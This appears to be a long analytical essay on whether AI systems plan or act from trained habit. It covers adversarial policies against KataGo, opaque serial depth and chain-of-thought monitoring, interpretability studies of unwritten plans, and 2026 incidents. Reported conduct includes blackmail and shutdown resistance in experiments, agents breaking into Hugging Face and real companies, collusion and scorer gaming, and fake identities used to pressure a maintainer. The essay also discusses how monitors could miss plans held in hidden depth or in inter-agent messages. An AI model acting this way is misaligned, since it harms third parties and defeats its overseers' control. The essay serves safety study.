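KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself, and with search it is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs purely to beat it. These attackers could play as many games as they needed against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network.

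The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched just eight positions per move, the same attack won only 15 per cent, although a version that used more computation to fully simulate KataGo's search still won 88 per cent.

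The researchers then blocked the trick with a rule about passing and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and leave it open to capture. The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo superhuman. It also won 72 per cent of games against the unprotected version when that version searched 10 million positions per move.

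More search therefore helped KataGo but did not fix its weakness, probably because the network guides the search. If the network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, the search may barely explore the moves that would save the ring.

Even amateurs could beat the attackers at Go. Wang and colleagues also found that human experts could learn the ring strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The programs' strength in ordinary play had not revealed this weakness.

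KataGo's developers tried to repair the program by training it on positions from the attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 positions per move. The developers added more attack positions in February 2024. Another attacker then beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even though KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The repairs seem to have made attacks harder to find without removing the underlying weakness.

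These results are evidence that people could find a counter to an AI system's trained responses. They are weaker evidence that planning would protect the system, because KataGo was planning when it lost.

### What carries over to the real world

Trained habits work well in games because a program can practise without risk. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in its longest training run, starting with random moves, and its losses used up only computing time. Each game also ended in a clear win or loss, which showed what to reinforce. An AI cannot rehearse a takeover this way, and there is no agreed score for how much influence an agent has gained.

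Games also favour search. The rules of Go determine exactly what the board will look like after each move, so the program can examine thousands of continuations without mispredicting any positions. Predictions about people are much less reliable, so the 2,130 points that search added to AlphaGo Zero are weak evidence of how much planning would add in politics, and Jones's exchange rate doesn't apply there either.

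The lesson about teachers applies better to language models. Much of the deliberation behind a chess network's move took place before the game, when Stockfish or a tree search analysed the training positions. A language model that has picked up routines from accounts of founders and generals might reproduce some of their good decisions without repeating their reasoning. But if the chess networks are a guide, it would do this best in situations similar to those the founders and generals had worked through.

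The attacks on KataGo also suggest that a company could look for weaknesses in a dangerous agent by testing a copy before release. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weaknesses by playing against a fixed copy for as long as they liked, using less than 14 per cent of the computing that had gone into training it. People who first meet an agent after it has begun to gain power would have far fewer chances to practise.

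## What language models can plan without writing it down

The chess network that seems to look ahead chooses each move in a single forward pass. A language model runs a new pass for every token (a word or word fragment), and each pass can draw on the earlier ones. Knowledge that never appears in the text can affect in three ways what the model writes.

A model can answer a question without written reasoning by giving a stored response. Asked for the capital of France, it writes "Paris" because training has linked that answer to that question. A model might also compare options within one forward pass. Asked to choose between two contractors and reply with a single letter, it could weigh their prices against their deadlines and write only "B". Finally, a model might hold a plan across many words, for example by choosing the last word of a line of verse before writing the first.

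A plan held across many words could be habitual competence, where the model produces a stored response, or tacit planning, where it silently compares options. For example, a model writing a complaint to an airline may already represent the closing demand for compensation when it writes the first sentence. It may have compared that ending with others, or it may have learned it from training text in which complaints usually end that way. So evidence that a model represents the ending in advance isn't enough to show that it deliberated.

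### How much fits between two words

A network can do many calculations at once within a layer, but a calculation that needs the result of an earlier one usually has to wait for a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can take in one pass, however wide the layers are.

Starting another pass doesn't remove this limit. The new pass begins at the first layer, and each layer can use results from earlier passes only if lower layers computed them. Suppose a network with 100 layers reaches an intermediate result in layer 60 while writing one token. When it writes the next token, it can use that result only from layer 61 onwards, which leaves 40 layers to build on it. A result from layer 100 can reach the first layer of the next pass only as a written token.

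In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) concluded that long chains of reasoning in which steps depend on earlier ones must pass through the chain of thought. They expected any AI system capable of a sophisticated cyberattack to rely on sophisticated planning and reasoning, some of which it would have to write down.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made the argument more precise. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest calculation a model can do without passing through something people can read, such as a written token. To measure it, they break the network into simple operations on at most two numbers each and count the steps in the longest chain. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.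 Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up.

For the largest version of Google's Gemma 3 model, they calculated a depth of at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the longest text the model accepts, this comes to 11,662, and halving the length of the text reduces it by only 20. Much of this depth goes into adding up long lists of numbers, so the model can't take anything like 11,662 steps of reasoning in a pass.

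The limit restricts the length of a plan much more than the number of options. Picking the highest of 1,024 scores takes ten rounds of pairwise comparison, so a network could in principle compare a thousand actions in a few layers if it could predict their immediate results all at once. Predicting an action's consequences ten moves ahead is harder, because each prediction may depend on the one before. In one pass, an agent could easily decide whether to reserve a spare machine, but it probably could not work out for the first time how to win over a government.

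Complexity theory gives some support to this distinction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 paper by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on planning when actions have uncertain results, the kind of problem the equation for Q(s, a) describes. If some widely believed conjectures are true, low-depth circuits can't solve this problem in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

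However, the theorem concerns how depth must grow as problems get larger. It doesn't give the size of plan at which a network with a depth of 11,662 would fail. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who asked experts on circuit complexity about arguments of this type. He reported that their shared view so far was that we can learn much from a limit on depth only if the limit is very low.

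### Why the limit doesn't apply to habits

A table that lists the right output for every possible input can compute any function with little depth. Such a table would be impossibly large, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude it by limiting the size of the circuits they consider. But a stored response is like a small part of such a table. Looking it up takes very little depth, even if finding the right answer during training took a great deal of calculation.

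The serial-depth argument therefore applies to what a model can newly work out without writing it down, but not to how sophisticated its trained behaviour can be. Suppose an agent has learned a fifty-step routine for winning contracts. It can carry out the routine one step at a time, with the record of each step prompting the next. It never needs a long hidden chain of reasoning, and it may have nothing to write down except the steps themselves.

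Training can also teach a model to do reasoning silently that it used to write out. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, by Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a version of the depth measure for AI companies to report. The full document describes a training method that teaches a model to do several steps of its chain of thought within one forward pass. The network gets no deeper, but the model no longer writes those steps down. The chess networks that learned to imitate Stockfish's judgements without its search did something similar.

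A model that has to write its reasoning down can do so outside its chain of thought, such as in saved notes or messages to other agents. Redwood Research treats these as readable text too, so an agent that uses them has no more opaque depth than one that doesn't. But a company that reads only the chain of thought could miss a plan that its agents worked out in messages to one another.

The measure also counts text as readable if the model was first trained to imitate human writing, even if later training has made its reasoning hard to follow. Redwood Research chose this rule so that a company could calculate a model's depth before training it. A model with low depth must therefore write some text to carry out a long chain of reasoning, but people may not understand that text.

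### Loops and hidden memories

The argument would be much weaker for a network that could send hidden results back to its early layers. In an experimental design called COCONUT, the model uses its final internal state as its next input instead of choosing a word. It can do this many times before it writes anything, and each round adds the depth of a full pass through the network. A model that could also store internal states between conversations and build on them later would have no fixed limit on that depth.

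A looped transformer is a less drastic change. It runs the same block of layers several times before writing each token. Redwood Research gives a formula that approximates the depth of an ordinary transformer:

layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ T + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. Here, width is the number of values that the network passes from one layer to the next for each token. The table applies this to a hypothetical network with 100 layers and a width of 8,192, reading 131,072 tokens.

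| Design | Approximate opaque depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 8,600 |
| The same network, twice as wide | 9,000 |
| The original network, looped four times per token | 34,400 |
| The original network, feeding its internal state back 1,000 times | 8,600,000 |

Making the network wider greatly increases the number of calculations but hardly changes its depth. Redwood Research found no openly available model that reasons in writing with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any company's private model had more than twice that. Depth had grown slowly in recent years because developers had mostly lengthened their models' reasoning by having them write more.

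In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used loops in part of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model.

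A looped transformer can still write out its reasoning, although Kahn describes it as a model whose only output in natural language is its final answer. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress the chain of thought. It adds hidden computation before each token, just as extra ordinary layers would. He accepts that a model with more loops may need to write fewer intermediate steps, but says the same would be true of a larger model. The forum commenter 1a3orn notes that a block of 50 layers that runs four times has no more serial depth than 200 layers that run once.

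If Pachocki's figure is right, the serial-depth argument applies to Astra about as well as it did to earlier models. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noted that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model whose number of loops is adjustable but currently set low. The number of loops can be adjusted in at least one small model. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a 2025 model called Huginn made good use of 64 loops even though it had rarely run that many in training.

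The same essay guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. Its survey of published research, which an AI model compiled, lists only two loops for the largest published looped model. More loops may not improve large models enough to justify the extra computation. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these reports whether that is true of Astra.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers have found direct evidence that language models plan a little way ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings before it had written any of the second line.

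They then altered this activity. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote one ending in "green". In each case, the line led naturally to its new ending, so the representation was guiding what the model wrote.

The experiment doesn't show that the model predicted how the line would turn out with each of the two possible endings and chose between them on that basis. The model may have had a stronger association with "rabbit" because of the carrot. Rhyming is also a well-practised skill, and people who write verse learn to think of the ending early.

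In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied such unwritten words more systematically, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they measured how small changes in the model's internal activity affected its tendency to write that word, immediately or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gave them a pattern of activity for each word, which they could look for as the model processed a new text or replace with another word's pattern.

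After the model read "The soldier marched into the night", the pattern for "fight" was active before it began the second line. It then ended that line with "coming fight". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending became "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" matters most here because it means that a word the model had not yet reached was influencing the word before it.

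This is good evidence that the model had a plan, but not that it stored the plan. In this type of experiment, the researchers changed the pattern at every position in the text, so the results don't show whether the model held "fight" in memory throughout the line or worked out a suitable rhyme again before each word.

### Silent chains of reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues also tested reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. The model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, so it had to identify the animal before it could answer. The pattern for "spider" appeared in its middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

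They repeated this with 50 questions that each had one unstated intermediate step. The exchange produced the answer that fitted the new intermediate word in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The pattern for "ant" might already have contained some of the pattern for "6", so the researchers also exchanged the answers directly. Changing the intermediate word had its effect in earlier layers than changing the answer did, which suggests that the model used the intermediate word to find the answer.

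A calculation with three operations shows how such steps use up depth. Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing down any intermediate results. The number 21 became the most prominent about 70 per cent of the way through the layers, 42 replaced it about 8 per cent later, and 49 replaced 42 only near the end. The patterns that Gurnee and colleagues study carry meaningful content from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through. If every dependent step needed 8 per cent of the layers, only six or seven steps would fit in that range. This is a very rough estimate from one calculation, and other steps may take fewer layers, but it is far below the thousands of operations that the depth formula counts.

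In the experiment closest to a practical decision, the prompt contained a history of choices between A and B, ending with A, and a statement that the latest result had made the model happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its choice, then reply with one letter. Representations of words such as "repeat" or "switch" became active inside the network, and swapping them reversed the model's choice.

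So the model made a decision without writing down any reasons. But repeating what went well and changing what went badly is a simple rule that an animal acting from habit could follow. Showing that the model deliberated would take something like the devaluation test.

The model also seems to have little capacity to compare options without writing them down. When it read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were detectable at any one time, and only one or two in any single layer. It could hold two simple thoughts at once when told to, but struggled to do a multi-step sum while thinking about something else. A network might have enough depth to compare several elaborate plans in one pass and still be unable to hold them all at the same time.

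### When silent words make no difference

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test comparable to the devaluation tests on rats, but inside a network. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

When asked which language the passage was in, the model now said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The results were much the same across eight passages. Language models are trained mostly to continue text, and the model evidently did this without using the representation it needed to answer questions about the language.

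The researchers then removed the ten most active word patterns at each position, not counting those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across enough layers, the model could answer almost none of the questions that required an unstated intermediate step. It still did as well as before at judging whether a review was positive and at answering multiple-choice questions from memory.

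The same experiment tested whether written reasoning can replace silent reasoning. Removing the patterns made the model worse at school mathematics problems when it had to answer directly. The effect was much smaller when the model could write out its working, because it no longer had to keep the results it wrote down in its internal state. The model and the problems were the same in both cases, so this is better evidence for the serial-depth argument than a comparison between different models would be.

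The Spanish passage suggests that this method could miss dangerous plans. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that harmful behaviour could bypass these representations if the model had practised it enough. Their method also finds only single words and doesn't show how the model relates them. If "server", "owner" and "shutdown" are all active, the model might be planning to stop the owner from shutting down a server, or it might be reading a message in which she says she will shut it down.

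### Strategic words in a test

The method revealed strategic content that the model had not written. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario as an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the assistant down. While the model was reading them, before it had written anything, the words "leverage", "blackmail", "threat" and "survival" became active.

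The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" were also active, and the model often wrote that the scenario looked like a test. When the researchers suppressed the words associated with testing, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or about 7 per cent.

The model represented both a threat to its own operation and a way to put pressure on the person responsible, which someone who read only its behaviour in the original runs could have missed. This is some of the knowledge that strategic awareness requires, but Carlsmith's definition also requires the system to use such knowledge in making plans.

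The active words could mean that the model was assessing its options or only that it understood the story, since a human reader of the same emails would also think of blackmail. In the runs where the model did attempt blackmail, it wrote down at least some of its reasoning. In one published excerpt, it treats the shutdown as real and decides to use blackmail. This fits the experiments with sums and rhymes, in which silent processing supplied a few important concepts but not a long argument.

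### Puzzles with unfamiliar names

Planning is most useful when practised responses fail, so it matters how models perform on unfamiliar problems. PlanBench, a set of planning tests that Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022, includes a classic puzzle about stacking blocks. The model reads the rules, the starting position and the goal, and must produce a sequence of moves. A second version replaces the names of the moves and relationships with unrelated words but keeps the logic the same.

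OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary puzzles but fewer than 5 per cent of those with renamed moves. A program that planned from the stated rules would have done equally well on both. GPT-4's skill must have depended heavily on familiar words, so the renamed puzzles were novel for it in the sense used here.

In 2024, the same research group tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. It solved nearly 98 per cent of the ordinary puzzles and about 53 per cent of the renamed ones. Written reasoning probably accounts for much of the improvement, since it gives the model somewhere to track where each block is. But o1-preview was also trained differently from GPT-4, so the comparison can't separate the effect of written reasoning from that of the other training differences. The gap between the ordinary and renamed puzzles suggests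 that o1-preview relied partly on familiar words even when it wrote out its reasoning.

These results are now out of date, and ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of the same ability. It consists of interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026, it reported a best AI score of about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation gave Astra's score in September as 62.7 per cent with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

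On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The model was the same, so the extra 37 points came from the software around it. A player has to remember what it has tried and what happened, and a system that does this badly will lose games even if the model reasons well about each move.

These scores therefore don't measure silent planning. Each game lasts many turns, and a model that writes reasoning can carry conclusions from one turn to the next in text. If Pachocki is right that depth had less than doubled since GPT-4, the scores also improved too quickly for depth to be a likely explanation. Better training, longer written reasoning and better record-keeping are more plausible causes, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

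They also don't show how unfamiliar the games still were. After March, developers knew what kind of test to prepare for, and training on similar games could have taught their models a general routine for exploring. That routine might be useful in many new places, but it would also make the games less novel, because a practised response would now succeed in them.

A more informative test would apply outcome devaluation to one of these games. After a model had learned the game, testers would tell it, in a form its training hadn't covered, that a previously useful move now loses. Running the test with and without written reasoning would show whether the model could stop using that move without writing anything down.

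## What AI agents were reasoning about when they exceeded their instructions

AI agents have taken access that nobody gave them, both in experiments and on real computer systems, and transcripts record what many of them wrote as they did it. For each case, it helps to ask whether the agent gained access or influence beyond what people had given it, whether it wrote about power or only about its task, and whether its steps looked like a learned routine or a plan made for that situation.

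### Experiments with blackmail and shutdown

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) contains some of the most openly strategic reasoning. Anthropic put 16 models from several companies into simulated scenarios in which they could pursue their goals only by doing harm. One resembled the email scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented "leverage" without writing it. In that scenario, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Anthropic attributes the harmful behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than to confusion or error, in a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

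A model that threatens an executive is trying to gain influence over him. It is less clear that these models came up with the threat by reasoning about their situation. Novels and films contain many blackmailers and many machines that resist being switched off, so a model might recognise the plot and continue it. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no case of this behaviour outside experiments.

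Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), giving each model a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

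Palisade's fuller study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems. The highest rate was 97 per cent, even with an explicit instruction not to interfere. But rates differed greatly between models, and also depended on the instruction's wording and position. Models obeyed it less often in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

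Researchers at Google DeepMind then read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's test and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal (*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*). When they told the model that allowing shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting.

A Palisade researcher replied that the two groups largely agreed. He also attributed the resistance mostly to something like a drive to complete tasks, rather than a general wish to survive, but thought that nobody yet understood models' motivations well enough. Other critics argued that the original instruction was clear. In their view, a model may recognise that staying on would serve many goals but still obey a firm order. Resistance disappeared after a clearer order, which fits their explanation and DeepMind's equally well.

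The models kept themselves running after being told to allow shutdown, but this gained them very little power, only the chance to finish some math problems. Palisade notes that models learn in training to get around obstacles, and a shutdown script that would keep a model from its next problem is one such obstacle. The argument from trained competence predicts this kind of carry-over from training.

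### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, there were 898 tasks, 198 of which had never been solved by any model.

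Three investigators, two from the AI safety organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant them to work alone, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents eventually ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and some later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

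Most of this began with tasks the agents believed were impossible. They soon found a way to produce the right flags without solving the tasks, but thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. They hoped Hugging Face held records showing how the scorer worked. The scorer didn't check how flags had been found, so the agents could have submitted theirs days earlier and received full marks.

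Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons 100 agents gave when they joined the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
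| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

None of these reasons was about power over people. But the 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials wanted access that could be useful in many ways, which is close to the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that stopped considering their own tasks and looked for access that might help the "collective". One of them wrote, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". The agents' aim began as a means of passing a test and became fairly general within a few days.

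The agents also knew that they had exceeded their instructions. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, and another carried on because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing the same. A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent did so.

Some of the reasoning was clearly deliberation. One agent considered an additional scheme for tampering with the scoring, but dropped it after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might have more than a 20 per cent chance of ruining its result. Others weighed whether to sacrifice their own tasks in experiments that would give the other agents useful information.

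Joining the attack often involved much less thought. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board around that time joined in, and many had no clear idea how the attack would help them. One agent had written that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents, so the agent may have followed the instruction out of trained habit.

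Training had prepared the agents in other ways too. OpenAI reviewed the training runs for the main model involved and found that agents were rewarded after probing their surroundings for unintended tools, and that they probed more often as training went on. Agents had also learned to leave messages for one another in places not meant for messages. They built their first message board in May, during training. Engineers wiped it in early July while repairing the system, without realising how important it was. By 8 July, agents had built another by a different method, and they went on to exploit previously unknown software flaws.

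So the agents had probably learned to contact other agents during training, but some of their methods were new. This is like the agent that plans a large job around a learned routine, except that these agents had to work out some of the routine's steps. The rewards also fit Turner's suggestion that training can reinforce gaining power along with the task that power serves. But OpenAI has not compared the model with one that never received those rewards, so we don't know how much difference they made.

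The investigators' figures are rough. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They found that it often took on the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they didn't have time to check its classification of motives carefully. But Adrien Carreira, who helped write the account by Hugging Face, which was on the other side of the attack, reached a similar view. He said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026).

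OpenAI could use the agents' mistake about the scorer to design a version of the devaluation test, run in a properly sealed environment. New agents would face the same impossible tasks and learn, after they began collecting credentials, that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that wanted access only to fool the scorer should then submit their flags and stop. Any that kept collecting credentials would be acting either from habit or from some other aim.

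### Agents that took real companies for part of an exercise

After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

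The three models involved behaved differently once they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In all four of these runs, it eventually wrote that the system was real but carried on. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

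Claude Mythos 5 made the most elaborate effort. It was trying to publish a malicious software package, which required an account. The account required an email address, and the email address required a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money to pay for the number, and when they failed, it found a way around the requirement. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company unfamiliar to the model, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems.

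A series of ordinary obstacles could lead an agent to seek money even if it had no interest in being rich. Each obstacle called for something the model had the skills to look for, and Anthropic describes the techniques used in all the break-ins as basic. But Mythos 5 also backtracked when one approach failed, as a planner would. The transcript shows a chain of means and ends, but not how much of it the model foresaw.

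Anthropic saw no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it was discussing an independent review with METR. False beliefs explain much of the models' behaviour, since a model that thinks it is attacking a simulation isn't knowingly taking anything from anyone. They explain less of what Opus 4.7 did, because it continued after recognising that the system was real.

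### Fake identities on GitHub

In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

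In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

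This agent sought influence over a person as well as access to a computer. It invented identities to suit a particular project and changed its story when questioned, which looks more like planning for the occasion than anything in Anthropic's incidents. Yet AISI believes the agent was trying to complete the challenge, and that the deception was a by-product. Faulty prompts had led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that the people were real.

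The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The name suits a system that grants a wish by means the person would never have agreed to, and a genie can do that by careful planning.

The 2026 incidents are good evidence that agents can acquire a lot of access without setting out to become powerful. But the agents planned extensively, mostly how to pass a test, so the incidents are weak evidence that habit alone could be enough.

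### Reasons and causes

This evidence comes from what the agents wrote, and their written reasons may not be what caused their actions. Agents can do only limited reasoning without writing it down, so they are unlikely to have worked out a long, unfamiliar scheme that way. But a trained tendency to gather access could affect their actions without appearing in the text.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. The transcript fits two explanations equally well. The model may simply have reasoned badly, or training on such challenges may have strengthened whatever lines of thought allowed it to continue, in which case the argument about the date was an excuse.

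The effect of instructions doesn't show whether planning or habit caused the behavior either. OpenAI found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ordinary ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. This might be because the agents read what their operator wanted and planned accordingly, or because the cues that usually trigger a habit were missing.

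Finding the cause would require studying how training produced the behaviour, which was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for inquiries into the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment gave rise to them. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, which investigators could compare.

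### How people responded

In 2026, people were often slow to notice threats to their control, although the argument for planning assumes that they will notice and adapt. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but nobody found them until July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not detected anything. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board, but the company did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. The agents had written quite openly about their plans. OpenAI later estimated that its system for monitoring chains of thought would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the company wasn't running it on those tests.

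Once people responded, the agents put up little organised resistance. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, one agent reported on the message board that its access no longer worked. Another blamed an overloaded service and waited for it to recover. Others kept going, turning back to OpenAI's internal systems and gaining more access there. But OpenAI and AISI could both stop the test runs, and AISI ended all of its own within an hour of the alarm. None of these agents had to keep its access against people who knew what it was doing and depended on it for something they were unwilling to lose.

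## What the answer does to the strategic-awareness premise

The agents that broke into Hugging Face collected credentials that could have served many purposes, but they wrote about little beyond passing a test. How we define strategic awareness determines both whether these agents had it and whether the first premise of the argument from power-seeking is true.

### Three readings of strategic awareness

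The phrase could mean at least three things.

- On the knowledge reading, a system is strategically aware if it can state accurately what having power would bring about.
- On the use reading, it must represent what power would bring about and use this in choosing what to do.
- On the tracking reading, it is enough that the system gains power where power would help it and leaves it alone elsewhere, whatever happens inside.

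Two imaginary models show how different these are. The first, an adviser, works for a consulting firm. It can explain what a manufacturer would gain by owning the only mine for a rare metal, or what an AI system could do with ten times more computing power. The firm also has it run the office computers, where it never acts on this knowledge. It uses the machines it has and stops when someone tells it to.

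The second model manages a freight company. It buys the warehouse that its rivals depend on, does favours for the officials who write port rules, and keeps copies of its software in three countries. It does such things only where they help the business, and in its transcripts it discusses only prices and delivery times.

| Reading | The adviser | The freight manager |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Aware | Unclear until someone asks it about power |
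| Use | Probably not aware | Unclear |
| Tracking | Not aware | Aware |

The adviser's restraint doesn't quite settle whether it has strategic awareness on the use reading. It might have considered keeping a spare copy of itself and decided against it, which would count as using what it knows about power. But the experiment with the Spanish passage showed that a model can also answer questions from knowledge that plays no part in its other behaviour.

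A version of the devaluation test would help show whether the freight manager is planning or acting from habit. Suppose the government announces that it will seize all private warehouses next month without paying for them, and nothing similar happened in training. A manager that buys warehouses for what it expects to gain from them will stop, while one that buys them because such purchases were rewarded in training will continue.

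### Which reading is Carlsmith's?

Carlsmith does not count knowledge alone as strategic awareness. He also requires a system to use that knowledge in making its plans, so the adviser would not qualify just by being able to answer Carlsmith's test question about computing power.

The tracking reading is harder to rule out, because Carlsmith applies his "close enough" standard to strategic awareness as well as to planning. However, his examples show that he requires more than behaviour that leads to a certain result. He lists forest fires among the things that don't plan, although a fire spreads to new fuel quite reliably. He also leaves it open whether AlphaStar plans, despite its long and flexible strategies in StarCraft, because he can't tell how far it acts in light of their long-term consequences. If tracking were enough, he could have concluded from those strategies that it does plan.

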